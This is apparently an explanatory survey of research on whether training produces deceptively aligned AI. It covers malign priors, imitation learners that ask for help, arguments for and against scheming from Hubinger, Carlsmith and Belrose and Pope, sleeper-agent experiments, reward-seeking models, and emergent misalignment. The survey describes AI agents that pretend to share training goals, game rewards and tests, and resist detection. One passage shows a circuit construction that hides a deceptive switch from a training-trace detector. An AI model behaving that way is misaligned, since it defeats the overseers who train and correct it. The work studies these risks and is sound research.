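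Others think the problem extends beyond this prior. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, replaces the part about Solomonoff induction with a more general argument. Another reviewer of Xu's essay expects the problem in any powerful predictor that favors simple explanations, uses hypotheses defined in terms of its own observations, and can estimate what other universes are likely to contain. This could include neural networks and learners with a speed prior, since one can reason about a simulation without running it. The reviewer's argument is informal and leaves the formal analysis for later. A commenter thought that people would rarely trust such reasoning enough to act on it, but that a machine trained differently might.

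### A learner that asks when its hypotheses disagree

One can build a learner that is safe as long as the intended program is among its leading hypotheses, so the prior need not rank that program first. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes such a learner, which imitates a person (the demonstrator) and can hand a decision back to them at any time. It starts with a prior over models of how the demonstrator chooses actions and updates it whenever the demonstrator acts. The prior can cover every program that runs within a time limit.

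At each step, the learner ranks the models by posterior weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action a, it then takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives:

$$\Pr(\text{learner does }a)=\min_{\pi\ \text{kept}}\pi(a),\qquad \Pr(\text{learner asks})=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi\ \text{kept}}\pi(a)$$

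Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The learner keeps the top two but drops the third, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. If the top model gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the second gives each 0.5, the minimums are 0.5 for left and 0.1 for right. The learner goes left 50% of the time, goes right 10%, and asks the demonstrator the other 40%.

Suppose one of the kept models imitates the demonstrator perfectly for a long time and then chooses something harmful. If the learner has also kept the true model, which gives the harmful action a very low probability, the minimum across the kept models is just as low, and the learner will almost certainly ask the demonstrator. The demonstrator's answer then reduces the weight of the model that switched. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an event that would be unlikely if the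 demonstrator always acted stays unlikely, up to a bound, with the learner in charge. They also prove that the learner asks less and less often.

Their toy example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Four yes-or-no features describe each restaurant, and each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12 = 531,441 possible models. A client leaves once the recommendations clearly don't match these probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client ever left. Clients need a recommendation at about three steps in eight, so the learner queried at roughly 4% of those steps.

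The guarantee requires the true model to have some prior weight, and α should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than that weight. The designers don't know the true model, so they have to estimate its weight. If they set α too high, the learner may drop the true model, and a group of deceptive models could then agree on a harmful action without triggering a question. If they set α very low, the learner keeps so many models that it asks questions constantly.

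A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's 2021 post about the paper, described a hard case with N equally likely hypotheses and N decisions. At each decision, at least one wrong hypothesis disagrees with the right one, and the learner can't tell which to trust, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions is proportional to 1/p, where p is the prior weight of the truth, which is far too many if the truth takes 100 bits to describe. Cohen considered this case unrealistic because most wrong hypotheses would make mistakes immediately, so a single answer would eliminate many of them.

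Another commenter sketched a rule for which the number of questions depends on a ratio instead. Suppose the deceptive hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε, the true one has at least δ, and every hypothesis makes a definite prediction of 0 or 1. The learner answers by itself only when the hypotheses for one answer outweigh those for the other by more than ε, or when no remaining hypothesis disagrees. Early on, each question eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, it eliminates at least one hypothesis with a weight of δ or more. The number of questions is therefore roughly

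$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

The ratio ε/δ again depends on how V + R + W compares with the length of an honest program. If the prior gives deceptive programs a combined 20-bit advantage over the true one, the learner needs about a million questions, and with a 100-bit advantage it would never finish. Asking for help can therefore make up for a prior that slightly favours the wrong program, but not for one that favours it overwhelmingly. The commenter who described the hard case thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2^100 or more.

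Running many hypotheses also takes much more computation than running one. And a learner in charge of something urgent may not be able to wait for an answer, especially if many such learners stop at once. Cohen and Hutter nonetheless argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners probably wouldn't cause human extinction, and they reply to six arguments to the contrary.

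### Would a smaller circuit leave out the decision?

The inhabitants of the other universe need an enormous amount of computation, which the universal prior does not penalize. Christiano suspected that the problem would disappear under a prior that does. In 2018 he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an agent with its own goals.

Intuitively, the shortest program or smallest circuit can't be deceptive. Suppose a circuit predicts well only because an agent inside it repeatedly decides to. Someone could replace the gates that make this decision with a fixed "yes". The new circuit could never decide to stop predicting well, and it would make the same predictions with fewer gates, so the original can't have been the smallest.

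This is difficult to turn into a proof. The replacement works only if the decision occupies its own part of the circuit, but the gates that compute it might also do other useful work. In an extreme case, someone could use cryptography to scramble the circuit so that no efficient procedure would find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof couldn't rely on an efficient procedure for building it.

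Even if the intuition is right, it rules out only circuits that contain an unnecessary decision. A small circuit could still be a simpler kind of rival to the intended program, such as the maze agent that goes to red things instead of doors, which has no such decision to remove.

### A smallest circuit that has to learn

Hubinger argues that the smallest circuit can be deceptive in the stronger sense if two premises hold. The first is that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough on average searches for a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then runs it. A typical task would be "classify this image according to this training data". Storing a solution to each task takes more gates as tasks are added, while a learning algorithm can use the same gates for all of them, so with enough tasks, learning should take fewer gates.

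The other premise is that on at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy. For instance, the quickest search might look for short programs, and the argument about the universal prior suggests that those can be deceptive.

Hubinger then combines the set into one large task:

1. A situation in the large task consists of one of the original tasks and a situation within it.
2. The large task begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, and never moves from one to another.
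3. Actions earn the same reward as they would in the original task.

For a circuit f, the expected reward V on the large task is then just its average reward on the set:

$$V_{\text{large}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{T}\big[V_T(f)\big]$$

The smallest circuit that reaches the required average on the set is therefore also the smallest that reaches it on the large task. By assumption, this circuit searches for a policy and then runs it. When the large task draws the original task for which the search finds a deceptive policy, the circuit runs that policy. So if both premises hold, the large task is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

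The earlier intuition is partly right in this case, since every gate in the circuit may be needed to search for a policy that works. But the quickest search doesn't necessarily find the quickest policy, so the policy it finds may include unnecessary reasoning.

### Where the argument is open to doubt

A commenter on Hubinger's essay observed that the proof uses no property of deception. One could replace "behaves deceptively" with "prints a blue square on some input", and every step would still hold. The proof doesn't use the assumption that the circuit performs a search either. It requires only that the smallest circuit for the set of tasks be deceptive on one of them. The converse is trivial, because a set can consist of a single task. The proof therefore establishes that the question about single tasks is equivalent to the question about sets of tasks.

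Hubinger agreed that the proof could be more general but replied that the account of search is there to make the assumptions plausible. This seems right, and it means that almost all of the case for deceptive circuits depends on those assumptions.

The premise about learning is especially doubtful. People train networks to recognise images because nobody knows how to write the program directly. That reason doesn't apply to the smallest circuit, which is by definition the best circuit that exists, whether or not anyone could find it. Another commenter therefore argued that if the smallest circuit would leave out an unnecessary decision to cooperate, it would also leave out an unnecessary search. It could instead work out which task it faces and run a good policy that is already built in.

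The premise might require a very large number of tasks. A circuit has no loops, so it needs separate gates for every step of learning. Suppose the learning process takes 10^15 gates and each built-in policy takes 10^6. Building in the policies then uses fewer gates if there are fewer than a billion tasks. If the policies share parts, as policies for similar tasks probably would, that threshold is higher.

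Hubinger replied with the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are too many such functions to store the answers, and stepping downhill from any starting point may well be the most efficient method. The commenter agreed that a table of stored answers would fail on an unlimited set of inputs, but still expected good problem-specific shortcuts to beat a general search.

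The example shows that the simplest solution to a task can involve a search. But this search returns a point, which has no goals and can't deceive anyone. For the whole argument to work, the simplest solution has to search through policies complex enough to contain their own reasoning. Such tasks may exist, but nobody in the discussion gave a specific one.

### Cause or bystander

Even if Hubinger's premises are true, it isn't clear that minimising the circuit causes the deception. The deceptive policy comes from the inner search, which selects policies by some other standard, such as brevity. Christiano later asked whether looking for small circuits can itself produce deception, or whether something else is always responsible.

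If small circuits are safe in themselves, designers could try to make any learning that happens inside the network favour small circuits too. A circuit that searches only for small circuits would then find safe policies. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", and knows of no objective that solves it. The loss function measures how well the inner policy performs, so it doesn't reward the outer circuit for finding a policy with fewer gates. Adding a penalty for gates would require a way to recognise the inner policy.

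If small circuits can be deceptive even without an inner search, making inner searches prefer small circuits too wouldn't help. Hubinger's argument doesn't cover this case. Its premises do imply that penalising computation can't be the whole solution, though it might still be part of one.

### Mixing length and speed

To avoid both simulated civilisations and lookup tables, one could penalise length and running time together, for example by adding c bits for each step a program takes. Here are three made-up programs that fit the same training data:

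| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Total at c = 0.01 | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| short, slow rival | 900 | 3,000 | 930 | 3,900 | 30,900 |
| intended program | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| lookup table | 5,000 | 100 | 5,001 | 5,100 | 6,000 |

The intended program has the lowest total for any c between 0.05 and about 4.4, but such a range isn't guaranteed to exist. If the short rival took 1,010 steps instead of 3,000, the intended program would beat it only with c above 10, where the lookup table beats the intended program. So the intended program has to do more than balance length and speed reasonably well. It has to beat every rival at the same exchange rate, and the designers have to find that rate without knowing what the rivals are.

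A strict time limit is another way to mix the two. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested giving equal weight to every program of N bits that runs within T steps. The resulting prior is computable and has an error bound like the universal prior's, but relative to the best program within those limits. Simulating our universe takes far too many steps, so the limit excludes the intended program along with the simulated civilisations. A critic in the same discussion expected the best remaining program to be an efficient learning algorithm with its own prior. The learner would then contain another learner, as in Hubinger's argument, and nobody would have chosen the inner one's prior. The commenter was content with any computable predictor that works well, regardless of its internal structure.

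A proposal in the discussion of Cohen's post applies the two penalties to different parts of a program. The prior first draws a set of physical laws, which must be short but can be slow to run. It then draws a random machine with a limited number of internal states, which must be fast but can be long. This machine turns the resulting world into observations. The rival program's main advantage was that its inhabitants could pick out the right data using few bits. This prior also allows the intended program many bits for finding the keyboard, so the rival should lose that advantage.

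A critic worried that a giant universe might perform every possible computation, so that the machine would only have to select the useful one. The proposer replied that any particular selection would be very improbable, because the prior draws the machine at random and doesn't favour machines with short descriptions. The critic's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that a written-down prior may differ from its designers' beliefs in respects other than finding data, and an intelligent opponent needs only one such difference to exploit. The proposer thought most of these differences would be harmless, since civilisations that evolved under a skewed prior would tend to target universes with the same skew.

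### Looking at what each gate did in training

Length and speed are totals, so they don't distinguish the parts of a circuit that do the task from the parts that detect an opportunity to behave differently. A training-trace prior is meant to distinguish them using the trace, a record of what every gate outputs on every training input. A circuit that behaves well in training and differently afterwards may contain a gate that signals "no longer in training", and this gate always outputs 0 in the trace. The prior therefore gives less weight to circuits with many gates whose output never changes in the trace.

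The penalty also affects the intended program if that program contains parts for rare situations. A circuit that controls a building may need a fire alarm, but if the training data contained no fires, the alarm looks just like the signal for switching behaviour.

The main objection is that a rival can hide the constant signal cheaply. Let f be the correct output and t the switch signal, which is 1 when two conditions u and v both hold. In training, each condition holds some of the time, but they never hold together. The obvious circuit computes t with one AND gate and flips f with one XOR gate, and the AND gate gives it away because its output is always 0. But suppose r and s are two unrelated input bits. Writing ⊕ for XOR and ∧ for AND, the circuit can instead compute

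$$f\oplus t=(f\oplus r)\;\oplus\;\Big(\big[(u\wedge(v\oplus s))\oplus r\big]\oplus(u\wedge s)\Big)$$

This takes seven gates instead of two, and every gate's output will normally vary during training. A stricter prior could also penalise pairs of gates that always agree in training, as u ∧ (v ⊕ s) and u ∧ s do here. More mixing in the rival could get around this rule, and each further rule would also penalise more of the circuits designers want to keep.

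## Whether a pretended goal is simpler than the intended one

An agent might only pretend to have the goal that training rewards, like the robot that goes to corner A until training ends. Such an agent can match the intended agent on every training example, so which one training produces depends on the prior. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, argues that training probably produces the deceptive agent, because almost any long-term goal can motivate good behaviour in training, including goals much simpler than the intended one.

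### Three agents with the same training record

Hubinger assumes that training eventually becomes so demanding that an agent can do well only if it fully understands what the designers want. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. The coin was always at the edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Moving the coin around exposes this mistake and lets training correct it. If the designers keep finding such cases, every agent that merely misunderstands the goal will fail somewhere, and three kinds of agent remain:

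1. An internally aligned agent has the intended goal built into it.
2. A corrigibly aligned agent has a pointer to the part of its world model that represents what the designers want, and it pursues whatever it finds there.
3. A deceptively aligned agent has some other long-term goal. It understands that it is in training, and it does what the designers want so that it can pursue its own goal later.

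Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible requires. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he follows the Bible just as closely because he doesn't want to go to hell.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls the deceptive agent a schemer if it games training to gain power for itself or other AIs later. He also considers an agent that understands its training and games it only because it wants the reward for its own sake.

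Which agent a network becomes may depend on what it happens to learn first. Hubinger calls training highly path-dependent if runs of the same procedure can end in very different programs. If path dependence is low, similar runs end in much the same program whatever happens early on, and the data and the prior are enough to predict it.

There is evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalise very differently, and identical reinforcement learning runs can succeed or learn almost nothing. As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites grokking, where networks eventually reach the exact rule, and the work of Mingard and colleagues on SGD and random sampling. He leans slightly towards this view. But even grokking shows some path dependence, since Varma and colleagues found that the critical dataset size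 depends on the network's starting point.

### If only the finished program matters

For the case of low path dependence, Hubinger splits the complexity C of an agent into three parts:

$$C(\text{agent})=C(\text{world model})+C(\text{optimisation process})+C(\text{objective})$$

The optimisation process is the machinery that finds ways to reach a given objective. All three agents have to understand the world equally well and be equally good at planning, so he treats the first two terms as equal. The comparison then comes down to the objective:

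- The internally aligned agent has to specify everything the designers want.
- The corrigibly aligned agent has to specify a pointer that leads to what the designers want in every situation.
- The deceptive agent can have whichever long-term objective is simplest, such as collecting paperclips or gold coins for ever.

Making the designers' objective more complex adds bits to both kinds of aligned agent but none to the deceptive one, so the deceptive agent should be the simplest of the three if the objective is complex enough.

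Hubinger first makes this argument by counting. There is essentially one way to have exactly the intended goal, several equivalent ways to point to it, and a great many long-term goals that would motivate pretence. A larger class takes fewer bits to pick out. If one program in a thousand belongs to a class, picking out that class takes about 10 bits. He then replaces the count with the length of the simplest member of each class, which he considers a good approximation under a simplicity prior. The approximation can fail when a class has many slightly longer members. A thousand goals that are each 10 bits longer than the simplest one together have about as much prior weight as the simplest one.

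Someone in Hubinger's audience objected that the deceptive agent must be more complex, because it needs a model of training on top of its own goal. Hubinger answered that it needs more computation but not a longer description. Its weights don't have to encode what the designers want, because the agent works this out from its world model each time it runs. The result exists only in its activations, the temporary values a network computes for a given input.

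A penalty on running time counts against the deceptive agent. That agent has to reason that doing the task now will help it get gold coins later before it plans how to do the task, while an aligned agent can go straight to planning.

Hubinger doesn't expect selecting for speed to help much, because he thinks it produces worse models. His main evidence is double descent. As researchers make a network larger, its error on new data may first fall, then rise to a peak around the size where the network can just fit the training set, and then fall again. In the language-translation experiment he cites, the smallest networks that fitted the training data had the worst test error. He concludes that real-world data follow a simplicity prior and not a speed prior, and that developers who want good generalisation will move further from a speed prior.

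This evidence seems too indirect for such a strong conclusion. The experiment varied the number of parameters, which limits the length of the programs a network can hold as well as its computation. It is also weak evidence about the effect of a mild penalty. In the earlier example that combined length and speed, a moderate penalty per step selected the intended program, and only a heavy one selected the lookup table.

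Hubinger also considers a penalty on average running time, which might arise if training rewards a model for keeping its written reasoning short on each question. On an easy question, thinking about deception would add unnecessary reasoning, so the model might answer honestly. On a question that already needs long reasoning, a few more steps might make little difference. He therefore expects a model that is deceptive on some inputs and not others.

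### If the path matters

For the case of high path dependence, Hubinger asks how many changes each agent requires and how much each change improves performance. All three agents start with proxies, which are rules of thumb such as "go right" that usually earn reward. Their world models improve during training, and at some point they include the fact that the agent is in training.

Internal alignment requires training to perfect the proxies before the agent understands its situation, an order Hubinger thinks is unlikely. Once a proxy is nearly right, correcting it further helps very little, whereas better knowledge of the world keeps helping. Developers also use far more computation for pretraining, which mostly builds the world model, than for fine-tuning, which mostly adjusts proxies. The main exception is a very simple objective. A language model in pretraining only has to predict text,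 so it might learn that goal exactly at an early stage, and Hubinger guessed that such models would probably not be deceptive.

Corrigible alignment becomes possible when an agent's world model represents the designers' wishes better than its proxies do. Training can then replace the proxies with a pointer to that representation, but the pointer has to be right. A duckling follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but may be a person if people raised it. An agent might similarly point to what a certain computer stores, what a certain person says, or what the person in a certain chair says. Each of these wrong pointers fails in some situations, and training has to correct each failure.

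Training can produce a deceptive agent just by extending a proxy goal into the future, from "get coins in this episode" to "get coins from now on". An agent that understands training will then work out that it should do what the designers want for now, and its performance will immediately reflect everything it knows about their wishes. After that, no training example favours one long-term goal over another, so the goal stays the same apart from effects such as weight decay.

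In a comment on Hubinger's talk, Robert Kirk doubts that extending a goal is such a small change. An agent trained on short episodes may have no concept of the long term and no ability to plan for it. Some proxies make sense only within an episode, such as "start wrapping up and present the work". Kirk also questions whether the world model would ever represent the objective more accurately than the proxies do. If the world model learns about the objective mainly because the agent is already using that knowledge as a target, the target will improve as the knowledge does, and the agent will move towards corrigible alignment.

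This last point is plausible for an agent that learns everything from reward, but less convincing for a language model, which learns about machine learning from papers and web pages regardless of its goals.

Gradient descent also changes weights in small steps, and Carlsmith asks whether each step towards a long-term goal would improve performance, since an agent that cares very slightly about next year may not yet have a reason to change its behaviour. He also doubts that pretending would reliably protect the goal, because training continues to adjust the network and may change the goal anyway if goals and abilities share weights. An agent that foresaw this would have less to gain from pretending.

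### What the deceptive agent also has to contain

A deceptive agent can't satisfy the designers unless its world model represents what they want. Kirk points out that it also needs some way of referring to this representation, so that it can plan to score well. An aligned agent could use the same representation and the same pointer as its goal. The intended goal would then add almost no complexity, just as naming the next street added almost none to a program that already had the map. The simplicity argument instead treats the world model as a fixed amount of complexity and the intended goal as an addition to it.

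Carlsmith makes a similar argument with numbers, but first distinguishes several meanings of "simple". Hubinger means the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language, and that length depends on the language. Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. A network has a limited number of parameters, so an algorithm that needs fewer of them leaves more for other tasks. He warns against a third usage, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand", because the claim that training favors simple programs is then true by definition and explains nothing.

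He then estimates how many parameters a simple goal could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts as complex as "honesty", and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters. A goal that took a single parameter would save at most 999,999, about a millionth of the model.

Even this is too generous, because both agents need the concept anyway. The relevant difference is how many more bits it takes to use one concept as a goal than another. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list. Pointing to item 15 takes 4 bits, and pointing to item 125,355 takes 17. If the list has 2^50 entries, every entry can have a 50-bit address. So if the intended goal has an address of roughly average length, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits. He doesn't put much trust in the list picture,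 but he takes the calculation as a reason to think the savings are very small.

Whether Carlsmith's figure of 50 bits is small depends on why training favours simplicity. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other work, then freeing 50 parameters out of a trillion should hardly affect performance. But under a simplicity prior, a 50-bit difference favours the simpler goal by about 10^15 to 1, however large the rest of the model is. Carlsmith finds the explanation from freed parameters more compelling but also takes the other seriously.

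Carlsmith suggests that the deceptive agent might also need extra parameters and time to reason about when to game training and when to stop. The table gives a made-up example that leaves out everything the agents share, including the concepts in the world model. The intended goal has a 50-bit address. Some goal suitable for a deceptive agent is among the first 100 entries, so its address takes 7 bits, and specifying that the goal extends over the long term takes another 10 bits.

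| Agent | Bits for the goal | Bits for "over the long term" | Bits for gaming training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internally aligned, goal written out in full | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| corrigibly aligned | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| deceptive, ordinary planning is enough | 7 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| deceptive, with special machinery | 7 | 10 | 60 | 77 |

If the shared planning process can work out the pretence by itself, the deceptive agent is 33 bits shorter than the corrigibly aligned one, and the prior favours it by about 9 billion to 1. If the pretence needs another 60 bits of machinery, the deceptive agent is 27 bits longer, and the prior favours the aligned agent by about 130 million to 1. Those 60 bits are less than 8 characters of ordinary text. Nobody can estimate an agent's length nearly that precisely, and a change of programming language could easily reverse the result.

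The extra reasoning may also make the agent worse at its task, because time a network spends on its own plans isn't available for the question it has to answer. If this makes the deceptive agent's answers worse by an average of only 0.0001 bits per example, its 33-bit advantage is gone after 330,000 examples.

Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He also thinks designers could increase this disadvantage, for instance by putting models under more time pressure or by making real opportunities to misbehave harder to distinguish from traps. But he accepts that it might be negligible compared with everything else that affects training. If a network has computation to spare, the extra reasoning might not worsen its performance on any example, and the advantage from the simplicity prior would remain.

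The simplicity argument also implies that if training selects strongly for simplicity and the path it takes doesn't matter, a deceptive agent should end up with the simplest possible long-term goal. Carlsmith's example is an agent that wants to maximise hydrogen although its training was all about gold coins. He is sceptical of this implication, and deceptive agents in stories usually have goals related to their training. One could reply that concepts which come up often in training are simpler for the network to use as goals. That may be true, but the intended goal and the reward come up more than almost anything else, so they would be simpler to use too.

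Marty and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by how quickly a network learns to use it. Researchers could use the same measure for the disputed quantity here, the complexity of using a concept as a goal. They could fine-tune copies of one pretrained model to pursue different goals that it already has concepts for, and compare how many examples each copy needs. The result would depend on the network itself rather than on a choice of programming language.

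Hubinger describes the designers' problem as the number of bits by which training favours a deceptive agent. A modest intervention might overcome a 10-bit advantage, but overcoming 10,000 bits would require a fundamentally different way of training. He said that a twofold or fourfold pressure against deception is worth only 1 or 2 bits, and that he would be surprised if the gap were that small. He put the chance of eventually getting deceptive alignment at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and at about 70% for language modelling, though he asked readers not to take the figures too seriously.

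### Counting goals and counting functions

Carlsmith gives the simplicity argument little independent weight. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than human-level, understands its situation, and has had standard training on varied, long tasks. This estimate draws more on a counting argument. He argues that if gaming training is a good way to gain power, a very wide range of goals would lead a model to do it, while the other goals that produce good performance are much more specific.

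Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 functions give the right answers to those problems, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to almost all the others. If counting functions were a sound way to predict the result of training, the network should have failed on new problems, but it generalised.

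Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on held-out data. The resulting networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but were right less than 53% of the time on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Many of them were close in weight space to the network that SGD found without this reward, which was right 98.5% of the time.

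Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no known reason to favour one. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For a falling die, one could list the six faces it can land on, or every orientation in space, most of which have the die balanced on an edge or a corner. They think treating all goals as equally likely is no better justified than treating all functions as equally likely.

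In the discussion that followed, Hubinger answered that one has to count programs, not functions. A shorter program leaves more bits that can take any value, so more programs of a given length contain it. In the addition example, a table of the 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits. If the rule takes 500 bits, then about 2^19,500 of all 20,000-bit programs compute the rule, counting bits that have no effect as part of a program's length. At most about 2^6,000 contain the table, even if we include every possible way of answering the other problems. Under this count, the network should learn to add.

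A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay used the same idea to show that the counting and simplicity arguments are equivalent. A program that spells out "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than one that says only "the goal is" and fills in the rest with whatever is in memory at that point. Suppose an agent stores its goal in 50 bits, only one setting of those bits is the intended goal, and one setting in eight is a long-term goal that would motivate pretence. The deceptive settings then outnumber the intended one by 2^47 to 1. In terms of simplicity, specifying that the goal is one that would motivate pretence takes 3 bits, while specifying the intended goal takes 50.

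Hubinger answers the parody, and the measurements on seven-input functions support his reply. But the reply doesn't establish the conclusion about deceptive agents, which also requires counting the programs in each class, including the machinery that a deceptive agent needs. Nobody has done this. Hubinger acknowledged that he had no airtight mathematical argument. He would have liked to count settings of a real network's weights instead, but didn't think anyone understood them well enough. Belrose objected that arguments about programs of varying length don't apply to a network of fixed size.

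Belrose and Pope also question whether an agent has a separate goal whose bits can be counted. The 50-bit example assumes that the goal is stored separately, so that it can change while the rest of the agent stays the same. They expect training to produce many habits that each apply in certain contexts, because a planner that can serve any goal has to keep a lot of information that its actual goal never requires. They see a goal as a convenient summary of behaviour. In their example of a hospital system, a language model proposes plans and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. They expect that, with more proposals to choose from, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room for ever, but would not start blackmailing the hospital's managers.

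If they are right, dividing an agent into a world model, an optimisation process and an objective poorly describes what training produces, and we learn little by comparing objectives. But the example involves a small fixed search over someone else's proposals, so it gives less reason for confidence about systems that developers train to plan over long periods.

Belrose and Pope say little about why training would disfavour scheming. They mention that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a deceptive agent has to change its behaviour completely in response to subtle signs that training is over. They also liken deep networks to collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty with long chains of reasoning. Both points are some evidence against scheming, but language models already have to respond to small changes, such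 as an added "not", and can write out long chains of reasoning. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%, which seems much too confident given how little of the argument is about deceptive agents in particular.

Successful generalisation in ordinary cases can't settle the issue either. Another commenter noted that in CoinRun, moving the coin in just a few percent of the training episodes was enough to make the agent go for the coin, although many stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. This is good evidence that networks don't pick at random among the rules that fit. But the CoinRun agent did not represent the fact that it was in training, and good performance on new levels wouldn't distinguish a competent deceptive agent from an aligned one.

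Hubinger has since put more weight on experiments. In one he cited in the discussion, his group deliberately trained language models to reason deceptively, then gave them standard safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones. He took this as strong evidence that training doesn't remove such reasoning merely because it is unnecessary. A critic replied that the researchers had trained the behaviour in directly, so the result is weak evidence about deception that arises from an agent's other goals. The experiment is evidence against the hope that training will eliminate deception just because it requires extra reasoning, but it doesn't show that training would produce deception in the first place.

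### When the intended agent scores lower

These comparisons all assume that the intended agent does as well in training as its rivals. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, drop that assumption. They treat a trained model as a collection of patterns, some of which act like motives, and ask how much each pattern's behaviour causes training to strengthen it. The outcome depends on both this selection and a prior over patterns, a combination they compare to Bayesian updating.

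Suppose developers train a model to write code and reward it for passing tests, some of which contain errors. A model that wants to do what the developers intended will sometimes write correct code and fail a faulty test. A model that wants the reward will pass it. Three kinds of model can therefore score higher than the intended one:

- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or wants influence over how the deployed system behaves, for its own sake.
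- A schemer wants something that such influence would help it achieve, such as more paperclips in the long run.
- A "kludge" has many narrower motives that together produce high reward, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing a grader when there is a grader.

This is the same problem as mistaken labels, but in an agent. If faulty tests put the intended agent 0.001 bits per example behind a schemer, the gap reaches 50 bits after 50,000 examples. That is the most that Carlsmith's list of concepts allows for the choice of goal. Improving the reward could then matter more than changing the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris also mention changing the instructions during training to match what the reward favours, so that a model that follows instructions gets the full reward.

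The priors favour different candidates among the three. Fitness-seekers and schemers may be simpler than kludges, because a single motive covers every situation. Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers, since there are many long-term goals and few ways of wanting reward. Speed favours fitness-seekers over schemers, because fitness-seekers don't have to reason from a distant goal to the reward, and it may favour kludges most of all. Mallen and Shlegeris don't estimate how large these effects are, so their model organises the considerations without settling which candidate the priors favour overall.

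They also describe how scheming could fade. If a schemer only ever pursues reward in training, its circuitry for other situations goes unused. Removing that circuitry would make the network simpler without lowering its score, and would leave an agent that just wants reward. Hubinger's account implies instead that a deceptive agent's goal stays fixed because nothing in training pushes against it. Which account is right may depend on how strongly training penalises unused circuitry.

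Schemers may also do slightly worse in training than they could. One that mistakes a test for a real opportunity to attack will reveal itself, and one that tries to copy its weights elsewhere takes risks that a fitness-seeker has no reason to take. Schemers also needn't have a single long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris point to Claude 3 Opus, which rarely schemes in general but does so in certain contexts that involve animal welfare or being harmless in the long run. These goals look nothing like the simplest possible one and are much closer to values its developers might have wanted.

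Developers select among models again when they test a model and retrain it if they don't like the result. In an honest test, they credibly offer the model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that wants only reward will accept, even though it knows the developers will then change it. A schemer that wants to be deployed will refuse, and so will the intended agent. Unless the developers can tell these two apart, the test will remove models that want only reward but keep the schemer.

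Mallen and Shlegeris accept that strong path dependence would make their model much less useful. For example, a network punished early in training for one kind of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. They also observe that current models often finish reinforcement learning without finding ways of cheating that the reward would have favoured, and stay close to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. For such models, the patterns that pretraining has made easy to reach may matter more than which goal has the shortest description.

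## Why fine-tuned language models learn broad misbehaviour from narrow data

Fine-tuning can teach a language model much more than its examples contain. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples that answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues note in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the dataset had only 6,000 examples.

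*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets from the original work. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made models broadly misaligned in the original tests, so insecure code alone doesn't explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on what kind of assistant would write such code for someone who hadn't asked for it.

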